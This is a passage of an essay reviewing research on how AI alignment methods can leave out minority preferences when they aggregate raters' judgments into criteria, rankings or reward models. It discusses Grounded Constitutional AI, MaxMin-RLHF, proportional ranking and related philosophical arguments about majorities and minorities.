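A list can also leave out something nearly everyone wants if the people who supplied the data had no occasion to ask for it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, tried to prevent this with Grounded Constitutional AI, which extends Inverse Constitutional AI by also using the reasons raters wrote for their choices and people's general statements about how an AI should behave.

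One of their examples shows why it helps to know a rater's reasons. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one politely asks what the two strange words mean. The rater preferred the longer answer because the first seemed snarky and dismissive. A language model given only the rater's choice might infer instead that people want more detail.

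The researchers took half of their ten principles from reasons in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human judgments on ordinary prompts. They scored each candidate principle by dividing the number of choices it predicted correctly by nine more than the number it applied to. The extra nine mildly penalises principles that rarely apply. Under this formula, the invented criterion "draw on the user's faith" would score 27/39, or 69%, while a criterion that applied to all 1,000 comparisons and was right 55% of the time would score about 55%. Inverse Constitutional AI would rank the second criterion higher.

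The other five principles came from PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Bell and colleagues grouped these statements using a clustering method designed to represent groups of opinion in proportion to their size, with clusters as small as three statements allowed. They then kept the five clusters whose statements were most similar in meaning. A small group could get its principle onto the list if its members put it in similar words, but the final selection no longer guaranteed proportional representation.

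Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the finished list next to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty-one preferred the finished list for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When asked which list a diverse community could more reasonably accept, 25 chose the finished list, 10 chose the other, and 16 saw no difference.

When another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, the advantage disappeared. They were no more likely to agree with the new principles than with the others, and rated the new ones slightly lower for fairness (4.08 out of 5, against 4.33). Bell and colleagues conclude that the composition of a list matters as well as its individual entries.

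A likely explanation is that people notice an omission only when they can compare whole lists. "Be clear" is a good principle, and someone who rates it alone has no reason to think about the rest of the list. One participant who saw both lists complained that the older method's list was mostly about style and did not cover ethical reporting. If so, high ratings for every criterion are poor evidence that a list is complete, since a devout rater could approve of all ten criteria even if none of them concerned faith.

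The experiment doesn't show whether the written reasons or the survey statements made the difference, because the new list used both and the old list used neither. The survey is the more likely cause. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of its statements but 0.7% of the reasons in HelpSteer2, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5% respectively. Participants mentioned safety, ethics or fairness in 70 of their explanations, and in all 70 they favoured the new list.

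Not everyone wanted these additions. Some participants chose the older list because they expected more direct answers from it, and a few disliked the new list's emphasis on safety, fairness or tone. The study was too small to show whether these participants had anything else in common. Bell and colleagues present the new list only as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and approve before anyone uses it.

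The researchers also trained a small model on each list, and the results are some evidence that omissions affect what a model writes. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers also gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and classified the responses themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the responses from the model trained on the older list, compared with 11% from the other model. But safety is a widely shared concern, so this was not a case of a minority value being lost.

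## Can the loss be reduced, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce the loss either by changing how a single list of criteria handles disagreement or by keeping more than one list, ranking or model. A single list takes fewer resources and is easier to inspect, but it produces the same result for two people who type the same words and want different things. Developers need some information about those people to serve them differently.

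### Repairing a single list

A criterion that states when it applies can turn a conflict between raters into two compatible instructions. In the invented dataset, "lay out the options without taking sides" beat "give firm moral guidance", so the devout raters lost all 24 of their comparisons about moral guidance. The list could instead contain "give firm moral guidance if the user mentions their faith, and otherwise lay out the options". For the table, suppose that the prompt mentions the user's faith in 12 of the devout raters' 24 comparisons and in 8 of the other raters' 176, and that the other raters want firm guidance a quarter of the time, whether or not the prompt mentions faith.

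| Criterion | All 200 comparisons | Majority | Devout raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lay out the options | 66% | 75% | 0% |
| Give firm guidance if the user mentions their faith | 70% | 73% | 50% |

The condition helps the devout raters only when the prompt reveals their faith. The half about faith applies to only 20 of the 1,000 comparisons, so on its own it would fall below Inverse Constitutional AI's default minimum coverage.

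Judges also have to interpret the condition. Caputo describes how courts settle the full meaning of a rule by applying it to many different cases. A developer could similarly attach example cases, with their rulings, to each criterion, including one in which a user mentions a church wedding in passing and doesn't want religious advice. Devout people would need a say in those rulings, or the examples would only give the majority's interpretation in more detail.

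Another way to reduce the loss is to require approval from every opinion group, as Huang and colleagues did for the public constitution. Their rule multiplies the groups' approval rates, so it gets stricter as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so the same statement would pass with three groups and fail with four. Scoring each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group would avoid this, since the score would stay at 0.90. Neither version lets a minority add a criterion that other groups reject.

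A list can also include a rule about disagreement, such as "on contested moral questions, present the main views fairly". This helps people whose view the chatbot would otherwise leave out. But it does nothing for raters who want firm guidance, and in the invented dataset it is nearly the same as the criterion of the majority that outvoted them. Someone also has to decide which questions are contested and which views are reasonable enough to include.

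### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer can also change what a chatbot is trained to maximise. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a chatbot to benefit whichever group it currently serves worst. They first choose a number of groups and give each its own reward model. They assign each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its group's choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, in each round of chatbot training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the chatbot in that group's favour.

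In the earlier example of the grieving user, the max-min rule would choose the mixed reply over the purely practical one. The mixed reply is worth 0.5 to everyone, while the practical one has a higher average but is worth only 0.2 to the minority.

The rule ignores group size, so it can greatly reduce the benefit to everyone else. It would cut the benefit to 99% of raters from 0.9 to 0.3 to raise the other 1% from 0.2 to 0.25. It also requires comparing scores from different reward models, but choices between answers do not put those scores on a common scale. Adding a constant to every score in one group's model changes none of its predictions but can change which group appears worst off.

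Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 71.6% of its choices and 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

The max-min chatbot beat the starting model in 60.0% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's taste, while a chatbot trained with a single reward model based on unequal groups won 45.1%. But the max-min method was trained on two groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model also trained on equal groups. In that comparison, the max-min chatbot's win rates were only 0.8 to 8.0 points higher across three pairs of groups. The test used just 50 prompts, so most of these gains could be due to chance.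 GPT-4 also both supplied the preferences and judged the responses.

The max-min method works less well when the worst-off group is also small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The method served the two groups about equally well only once the minority made up about 20% of the raters.

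A small group supplies too little data to train its own reward model. The margin of error in the theory shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on the devout raters' 120 comparisons has a margin about 2.9 times as wide as that of a model trained on all 1,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a few traits from everybody's choices and only the weights on those traits from each group's own:

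θ_u = B × w_u

Here θ_u describes the preferences of group u, the columns of B are the shared traits, and w_u is the group's weights on those traits. In experiments, this approach raised the win rate by up to 20% compared with the max-min method. It should help a minority that weighs the shared traits differently. It would help less with a trait that only the minority uses, because it would still have to learn that trait from the minority's few comparisons.

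### Declining to rank

Training methods usually force a ranking even where people disagree. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) instead sorts options into tiers and does not rank options within a tier. A dissent parameter, τ, sets the largest share of people who may be overruled on any comparison between tiers. At τ = 0, one option ranks above another only if nobody objects. If 12 devout raters out of 100 object to ranking one option above another, they can block it at τ = 10%, but not on their own at τ = 12%.

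The algorithm draws an arrow from A to B when placing B above A would overrule too many people. If arrows lead from A to B and back, directly or through other options, A and B share a tier.

These tiers can hide agreement as well as disagreement. Suppose all 100 raters prefer a warm secular reply to a cold secular one, but 12 devout raters put a prayer first and the other 88 put it last. At τ = 10%, the prayer cannot go above or below either secular reply, so all three end up in one tier, and the ranking omits the only preference that all the raters share, which is for the warm reply over the cold one.

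Large groups rarely agree enough for a detailed ranking. Kadekodi and colleagues applied the method to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. At the lowest τ that produced more than one tier, eight of the ten kinds were in the top tier. A complete ranking required τ = 48%. The method also treats missing judgments cautiously, so it may put every option in one tier when each person judges only a few, as in most preference data.

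In a test on DICES, the dataset of safety judgments, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise toxic conversations using labels from only five people, then checked them against the judgments of 118 others. The average error was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a Borda-style count. But they set τ just below one half, which allows the method to overrule two people out of five, so the lower error doesn't show that abstaining protects a minority as small as 12%.

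A chatbot cannot abstain in the same way, because it has to send the grieving user a reply. In the idealised formula for later training, two replies with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had before. If the starting model mostly writes secular replies, scoring them equally with religious ones means the trained model will still favour secular replies over religious ones.

### Three aims for more than one view

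Before keeping several lists, a developer has to decide how to handle the different views. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims in 2024, and Wu and Bodhwani use them to organise research on pluralistic alignment. The table adapts their example of a user who asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Aim | What the chatbot does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism) | Presents the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access | Check that it covers the views people actually hold and can defend |
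| Adapt to a chosen view (steerable pluralism) | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if asked to | Check that it follows that priority faithfully |
| Match the population (distributional pluralism) | Favours the three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, as the public does | Compare its answers with the public's |

A chatbot can present different views fairly but fail to adapt to the user. For example, a fair summary of religious and secular attitudes to death may be useless to a mourner who wants comfort from within her own faith. But a chatbot that adapts perfectly to each user may never show anyone another view.

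Researchers have paid much less attention to showing the range of views. Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 uses of matching, 16 of adapting and only 4 of showing the range among the 29 works that met their strictest requirements. None of those four checked the range against the views of a particular country or subgroup, so it is unclear whether such summaries include the views a cultural minority would want included.

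### How many rankings does a minority need?

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how well a few rankings can represent many. They start with n people's complete rankings of the same options and look for k rankings to represent them, so each of the k rankings stands for n/k people. They define three fairness conditions, which apply for every whole number t from 1 to k:

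- **Positional proportionality:** if at least t × n/k people place an option in their top ℓ positions, at least t of the k rankings must do so too.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if at least t × n/k people have the same set of options at the top, in any order, at least t of the k rankings must have that set at the top.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least t × n/k people prefer one option to another, at least t of the k rankings must agree.

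Halpern and colleagues prove that there is always a set of k rankings that satisfies positional proportionality, and always a set that satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions. Efficient algorithms can find a set of either kind.

The proof for solid coalitions treats each ranking as a path that starts with no options and adds one at a time, from best to worst. If there are n people and k rankings to produce, each person sends k/n units of flow along their path. For example, if 24 of 100 people have the same two options at the top and k is 9, that pair receives 24 × 9/100 = 2.16 units. By a standard result about networks, there are k whole paths such that the number passing through each set is at least the set's flow, rounded down. At least two of the nine rankings therefore have that pair at the top.

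Pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. For any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, Halpern and colleagues construct n rankings that no k rankings can represent proportionally on every pair of options. This happens because of cycles, in which each preference is reasonable alone but satisfying them all would rank an option above itself. Such cases may be rare, since their example of reducing four rankings to two uses 24 options, and an exhaustive search found no failures with seven or fewer. The problem also disappears if the options lie on one scale, such as secular to religious, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite.

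With k rankings, a minority that shares one ranking is guaranteed a place only if it makes up at least 1/k of the people. The number of rankings needed to guarantee its place therefore rises quickly as its share falls.

| Minority's share | Rankings needed to guarantee it a place |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 |
| 12% | 9 |
| 3% | 34 |
| 1% | 100 |

Suppose 12 of 100 raters are devout and prefer a prayer, then a gentle mention of faith, then a secular reply, while the other 88 prefer the reverse order. With eight rankings, each stands for 12.5 people, so the devout raters are just too few to be entitled to one. With nine, each stands for 11.1 people, so at least one must put the prayer first. The other raters are entitled to seven, and the remaining ranking can go to either group.

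Even this guarantee doesn't always preserve a group's whole ranking. In a more varied population, one of the nine rankings could put the prayer first, while another has the prayer and the gentle mention in its top two places.

With k = 1, a single ranking represents everyone, so the conditions protect only what everyone agrees on. Any one person's ranking satisfies all three conditions, even if 99 of 100 people strongly disagree with it. This case is the closest to a universal list, and in it proportionality gives a minority almost no protection.

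More rankings don't automatically give a minority more influence. Halpern and colleagues suggest that several reward models could vote on each answer as a jury. If nine models voted by majority, the one representing the devout raters would lose every dispute over religion. The minority benefits only if the chatbot sometimes follows that model alone, or uses it for users who want it.

The theorems concern rankings of a fixed set of options, and nobody has shown that they hold for written criteria. A ranking of three replies to one prompt isn't enough to determine which criteria should apply to a thousand other prompts. The method also needs complete rankings, while most raters compare only a few pairs.

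Multiple lists are also harder to read and compare, since nine lists of ten criteria contain up to 90 entries. The k rankings need not match those of any real person. Halpern and colleagues show that if the rankings had to come from actual people, it would sometimes be impossible to meet any of the three conditions.

### Replies in proportion to the population

A chatbot that cannot tell its users apart can still vary its replies. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the probability of each reply reflect the share of people who like it best. If 12% of people most want a prayer, the chatbot should offer one about 12% of the time.

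Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, but they do set upper limits. If only 12% of people prefer the prayer to the secular reply, no more than 12% can like the prayer best. Kim and colleagues therefore take each reply's worst result against any other reply, call it u, and divide by the total:

probability of reply i = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_M)

Here M is the number of replies. The table applies the formula to the 88 and 12 raters with opposite rankings.

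| Reply | Worst result (u) | Probability | People who like it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 88% | 78.6% | 88% |
| Gentle mention | 12% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Prayer | 12% | 10.7% | 12% |

The prayer gets nearly its full share. The gentle mention gets as much, although it is nobody's favourite, because we cannot rule out from the comparisons alone that 12% of people like it best. Kim and colleagues prove that every reply gets at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the u values (1.12 here).

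They also prove that no method can both guarantee every reply some fixed fraction of its share and always choose a reply that beats each of the others by majority vote. A developer can balance these goals by multiplying each u by e^(βu) before dividing by the total. At β = 5, the prayer's probability in the example falls from 10.7% to 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback chose films that won 77.8% of comparisons against a film picked at random, but it never chose some films that were people's favourites. The proportional method's choices won only 59.9%, but on average even the film that fell furthest short of its proportional share received about 49% of it. In a further test with a small language model and simulated raters, the proportional method was only about as proportional as a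 standard training method, so its advantage for chatbots remains unproven.

Matching the population also serves individual users rather badly. If 88% of users want a secular reply and 12% want a prayer, a chatbot that matches those shares gives users what they want 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), while one that always gives the secular reply does so 88% of the time. Under matching, users who want a prayer get one only 12% of the time, and 12% of the majority get a prayer they didn't want. Random variety is more useful when a user wants many ideas or a realistic sample of opinion than when the user is grieving.

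### Adapting to groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can serve them better than a random mix of replies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives an example in which two equally common types of user each value their own preferred reply at 1 and the other type's at 0. Any fixed mix of the two replies gives users an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred reply raises the average to 1.

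The paper's method, GLHF, trains one policy (a rule for choosing replies) that depends on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so one person might be both devout and over 55. With only ten groups, training separately for every combination could split the data 1,024 ways. GLHF instead learns reply probabilities for each group, combines them for each user, and updates them after that user makes a single comparison.

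The number of raters needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the raters. If that share is 3%, the total sample must therefore be about ten times as large as if it were 30%.

The researchers tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which treats everyone alike. This means the group's benefit rose from about 78% to 93% of what the best fixed mix for that group could provide. Disagreements about coffee don't involve religion or politics, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle a clash of values.

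GLHF requires the groups to be known in advance, along with each person's membership during both training and use. If membership does not predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a chatbot that ignores groups. This is a serious limitation, because nationality, religion and age often predict individual judgments only weakly. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members share a favourite reply, so groups based on past choices may be more useful than demographic ones.

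Group lists also risk stereotyping. If 80% of devout users want religious comfort and the chatbot offers it to all of them, it misjudges one in five because of a label. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of the group's observed preferences. Using smaller groups doesn't necessarily help, because each estimate is then based on fewer respondents.

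Giving devout users a different default also reduces their privacy, because the developer has to ask about their religion or infer it from their conversations, and perhaps store it. Some users would reasonably prefer a worse reply to a permanent record of their faith. The people most likely to benefit from a separate list of criteria may also be most at risk if someone misuses the record.

### Adapting to individuals

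Learning from a person's own choices avoids group labels but requires more data from each person. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of reward models. Several small models (experts) score each answer, and a router sets the weight of each expert's score based on the prompt. To personalise the system, the researchers retrain only the router on one set of preferences.

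In conventional mixtures, the experts learn to behave almost identically, so the router has little to choose between. Wang and colleagues added training penalties that make the router rely on fewer experts and the experts differ from one another. With 50 examples of new preferences, their system improved by 25.8 points on a personalisation test, compared with 9.6 points for the same design without the penalties.

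The penalties also made the experts easier to interpret. On questions from Reddit, about 85% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from a single category, such as cooking or fiction, compared with 61% in a conventional mixture. Overall accuracy fell by two to three points. But these categories describe topics rather than values, so knowing that a system uses its cooking expert doesn't reveal whether it respects a user's dietary laws.

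Fifty examples are a lot to ask of someone who only wants one reply, and they may still miss rare criteria. If a person's faith matters in 3% of comparisons, there is a 22% chance that none of the 50 involves it. A personal list of criteria would have the same problem. Findeis and colleagues' small tests suggest that such a list can fit its owner better than someone else's list does, but they don't show that it captures what the owner cares about most.

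A written instruction may take less effort. A user who tells the chatbot "when I'm upset, draw on my faith" supplies a rare criterion in one sentence, without making comparisons or letting the system guess. Users can also read and edit the instruction. But the work falls to people whom the default serves badly, while those in the majority get suitable replies without asking. The option also doesn't help people who don't know it exists.

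Adapting to individuals could also create echo chambers, in which people hear only views they already hold. Offering religious comfort to a believer seems harmless in this respect, but tailoring an account of an election to each user's politics would be more worrying. A developer could let users choose the tone and moral perspective while keeping facts the same for everyone, and could still show opposing views on public questions. The coffee, film and mixture experiments measured how well a system matched preferences, not how people's beliefs changed over time, so they offer no evidence about how serious this risk is.

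### When everyone needs the same answer

Personal lists cannot help when the same decision has to apply to everyone, such as the wording of a public statement or a rule about which posts a website removes. People can still help draft the statement or rule. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system for this purpose, in experiments with 5,734 participants.

The participants first wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. The system then generated many possible group statements and simulated an election among them by predicting how each participant would rank them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains. Participants ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms. The system produced revised statements, and the participants ranked those to choose a winner.

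According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. The AI's and mediators' statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

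The AI therefore did about as well as a human mediator for dissenters, and its improvement was among the other participants. Tessler and colleagues also analysed the text of the statements and found that successful ones incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But a statement can mention an objection and still recommend what the objectors oppose. Participants' opinions also moved closer together afterwards, which could mean that they had found common ground or that dissenters had given way.

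The Habermas Machine's main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population. But in the 2025 test, language models' summaries of opinions under-represented minority positions. The two studies used different systems and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. It may matter that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise a draft before it became final, which raters usually cannot do when a developer distils their choices into a list. Showing raters a draft list and asking what is missing would improve the process with little extra work, though the developer would still have to decide which objections to accept.

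## When is it right to leave a minority's preference out?

If a developer asks raters what is missing from a draft list of criteria, the raters will probably request more than a short list can hold, including some things that no list should contain. Calling an omission "erasure" implies that it wrongs someone. Whether it does depends partly on whether the rater has lost a preference, a value or a claim on other people.

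### Preferences, values and claims

Suppose a devout rater picks the religious reply to the grieving user. Her preference only ranks one reply above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept for this reason, and argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If she picked the religious reply because it was better written, a list of criteria that includes good writing but omits faith still captures her reason for choosing it.

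She may instead believe that mourning belongs within her faith. This belief is a value, because it matters to her well beyond this one comparison. A list of criteria without it will serve her worse, so the developer needs a good reason to leave it out. Limited space may be such a reason, since ten criteria cannot cover everything anyone finds important.

A claim is something a person may demand of others. A religious rater can reasonably demand that a chatbot not mock her religion when she asks it for comfort, but not that it offer a prayer to an atheist. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes rights as individuals' claims against collectives that "resist aggregation", so a large number of people on the other side does not defeat them. If the rater has a claim against mockery, the developer should honour it even if 88 of 100 raters find the mockery funny.

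The dataset records the same choice in each case, so a developer cannot tell from the choice alone whether dropping the criterion behind it would be trivial, regrettable or wrong.

### The case against omission

The philosopher John Stuart Mill warned about the "tyranny of the majority" in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought social pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it leaves fewer means of escape and reaches further into the details of life.

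Mill also wrote that an opinion about conduct, if given without reasons, counts only as one person's preference, and that pointing to others who feel the same makes it "only many people's liking instead of one". Most preference data consists of choices without reasons, so by this standard a vote of 88 to 12 shows which answer will please more people, but not that the 12 are mistaken.

Mill also denied that someone's offence at an opinion deserves as much weight as the holder's attachment to it. He imagined a mainly Muslim country that bans pork for everyone. The majority's disgust would be sincere, but he held that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. Similarly, a secular rater who rejects a religious reply to a believer's prompt is expressing a preference about what somebody else should read. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's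 conduct can restrict those people's freedom. On this view, a developer should discount some of the majority's votes before concluding that the minority lost. The discount would matter less for Chatbot Arena, whose raters write their own prompts.

However, Mill was writing about compulsion, and a secular reply doesn't compel anyone, since the user can ask again. His argument is stronger against criteria that make a chatbot refuse a request, because the user may then be unable to get the answer from it.

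In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to putting all values on one scale. He argued that human goals are many, that some cannot be measured against one another, and that a single scale would turn moral decisions into something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, but a forced choice between the two would still be recorded as a preference for one.

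Berlin's argument is a stronger objection to a reward model's single score than to a list of criteria, where the rival values can at least be named. But even a fair list may leave some values out, since Berlin thought it a necessary truth that we cannot have everything. He also accepted that societies restrict liberty for good reasons, as when they make children go to school. On his view, leaving a preference out can be right even when someone loses something important as a result.

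Another objection is that leaving out a minority's preference can mean ignoring what the minority knows. "Epistemic injustice" is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, and *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reward models. Developers often ask raters whether a text is harmful or truthful, rather than which text they enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most raters may miss antisemitic tropes, for example. The few who recognise a trope would then be outvoted because they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting the raters whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about its effects.

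Gowaikar and colleagues measure how unevenly a model's errors fall across raters by comparing its average error with its error for the rater it predicts worst. They also borrow measures of income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient. They tested models on judgments about AI-generated images, jokes and street scenes in Montreal, and found that the models predicted some raters' judgments less accurately than others' even when overall accuracy was high.

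But a method that predicts some raters less accurately than others is not necessarily unjust to them. No model can predict someone who clicks at random, so the least accurately predicted rater may just be the most careless. If the method fails to predict a rater with an unusual sense of humour, it has not necessarily wronged them by discounting something they know. The charge of injustice is most convincing when raters know something relevant, such as which words people use as slurs, and the method treats their knowledge as noise.

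### The case for a short common list

Gabriel starts from the fact that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone who disagrees, even if the doctrine were true. He therefore turns to the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different reasons accept the same principles for a particular purpose. A Muslim and an atheist could both accept "do not humiliate the user" without agreeing on why humiliation is wrong.

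This gives a principled reason for keeping a list short. A list that contains only what people can accept from different starting points leaves out both the devout raters' beliefs about God and the atheists', so neither group governs the other through the list. The weakness, as with the American public constitution, is that the chatbot's existing leanings may determine whatever the list leaves open.

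Gabriel looks to human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, for a consensus that crosses borders. Rights can also protect minorities in a way that distillation cannot. A filter would drop "do not demean people for their religion" if that principle applied to too few comparisons or if most raters chose against it. A developer can keep it in either case by adding it as a right. A short list with a few such rights might therefore be safer for the devout raters than a much longer one that contains only what the data support.

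Rights leave many questions open, though. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. A right not to be demeaned would protect the grieving believer from mockery without entitling her to religious comfort.

Agreement on principles can also be weaker than it appears. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial differences over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. Private industry had written the largest share of the guidelines, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

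Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue more combatively for common standards. They say that representing people's values faithfully would often be a mistake, because harmful views can be very popular. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary. They propose a non-negotiable floor, which is that AI should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, AI could adapt to local conventions and to differences such as individualism versus collectivism.

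This is a good reply to anyone who treats every lost preference as an injustice. But it doesn't support a filter that removes "draw on the user's faith", since comforting a believer through her religion need not breach Kazeev and Phan's floor. Their floor permits much that a short list of criteria would omit. They themselves call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.

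The floor also seems too thin to do everything they expect of it, such as keeping AI from endorsing caste segregation. Accuracy would stop a chatbot from calling same-sex attraction an illness, but it doesn't establish that people from different castes should be free to marry. Lawfulness may not help either. Kazeev and Phan define it as predictable and impersonal rules, rather than obedience to every statute, but officials can apply an unjust rule predictably. Ruling out caste segregation takes a moral commitment to equality, such as the one behind human rights.

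### Negotiating the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate its standards, instead of a developer inferring them from people's choices. They treat choices as evidence about people's values. The standards would depend on the system's role, so a personal assistant and a self-driving car could have different ones. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

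Negotiation could produce criteria that distillation would miss. Devout and secular raters may never agree on the best reply to the grieving user, but both might accept "follow the user's lead on religion". A method that uses only which reply each of them chose is unlikely to produce this compromise.

If the parties cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest separate systems, provided that one group's system does little harm to others. Where the potential harm is serious, they hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards. They also suggest using standards that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. This makes the proposal more practical but brings back some guesswork, because someone has to predict what absent people would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this approach, proposing that AI systems approximate an ideal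 agreement when they lack the time or resources to work it out in full. A distilled list might serve as such an approximation, but a developer would still have to ask minorities whether it represented them accurately.

Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation could endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. A small group may also have little to bargain with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to prevent both problems by asking for standards that developers can justify to each party "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". But it is then difficult to decide whose objections are reasonable.

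### When including a preference does harm

In one of the CoVal prompts, a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Suppose 12 of 100 raters prefer a reply that helps him. A developer should leave their preference out, because raters have no claim to a reply that helps him deny women the fair treatment they are owed. The developer should leave it out even if 88 raters held it.

Deciding what counts as harm is harder. Mill did not count offence as harm, however intense, and this distinction limits minorities as well as majorities. The devout rater can object if a chatbot mocks her faith while she is grieving, but she has a much weaker case for making it refuse to write religious satire for somebody else.

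Including a group's criterion can also harm people inside the group. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin described a "real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. According to a review in Times Higher Education, she argues that most minority cultures subordinate women, so group rights would strengthen a group's elite and keep its women subordinate.

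Giving each community its own list could also leave out a minority's preferences. Suppose that 9 of the 12 devout raters want a chatbot to recommend deferring to family elders about marriage, while the other three want help making their own decisions. A list distilled from all 12 would probably favor deferring to elders. If a developer used that list out of respect for the community's culture, a young woman from the community who asks how to turn down a match could get worse advice than she would from the universal list.

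Mill considered a similar conflict over Mormon polygamy. He strongly disapproved of the practice and thought it violated the principle of liberty, but he opposed outside interference as long as anyone dissatisfied had "perfect freedom of departure". For a chatbot, this suggests that users should choose a group's list for themselves and be able to leave it privately at any time. Even then, a lack of complaints would prove little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation.

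According to Publishers Weekly's summary of her book, Okin held that all cultures, including majority ones, subject women to derogatory treatment, so her argument doesn't make the majority's list neutral. It also doesn't justify leaving out an explanation of a practice. An answer to CoVal's question about polygyny in Senegal could include the Islamic context that the short list dropped and also describe how polygyny harms women, without pressing anyone to accept the practice.

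### When a universal criterion is a local custom

Mill observed that people continually mistake custom for nature, so that the rules of their own country seem self-evident. Kazeev and Phan provide a small example, probably in jest. They would let AI adapt to local date formats and dietary habits but not to local units of measurement. Their reason is that imperial units are "an offense against science and common sense", though an American cook who is used to those units might disagree.

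Honesty is a more serious example. Kazeev and Phan answer the charge of cultural bias by arguing that their standards are measured against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for instance, is measured against reality, and honesty against what the AI system itself represents as true. But whether a statement misleads someone also depends on what the listener expects. An Iranian who follows the etiquette of taarof by at first declining a friend's offer to pay does not deceive a friend who knows the custom. If a judge treats the polite refusal as dishonest, it is applying another culture's expectations as if they were universal.

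The arguments for a common list do little to justify leaving taarof out. The custom harms nobody in this case, and no external benchmark makes the other reading of "respectful" correct. Iranians would also have good reason to object if they took part in a negotiation. The developer's best remaining reason is that the custom affects few comparisons. That might justify leaving it out of a ten-item list, but not defining "respectful" for everybody in a way that makes taarof wrong.

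### Average welfare or the worst off

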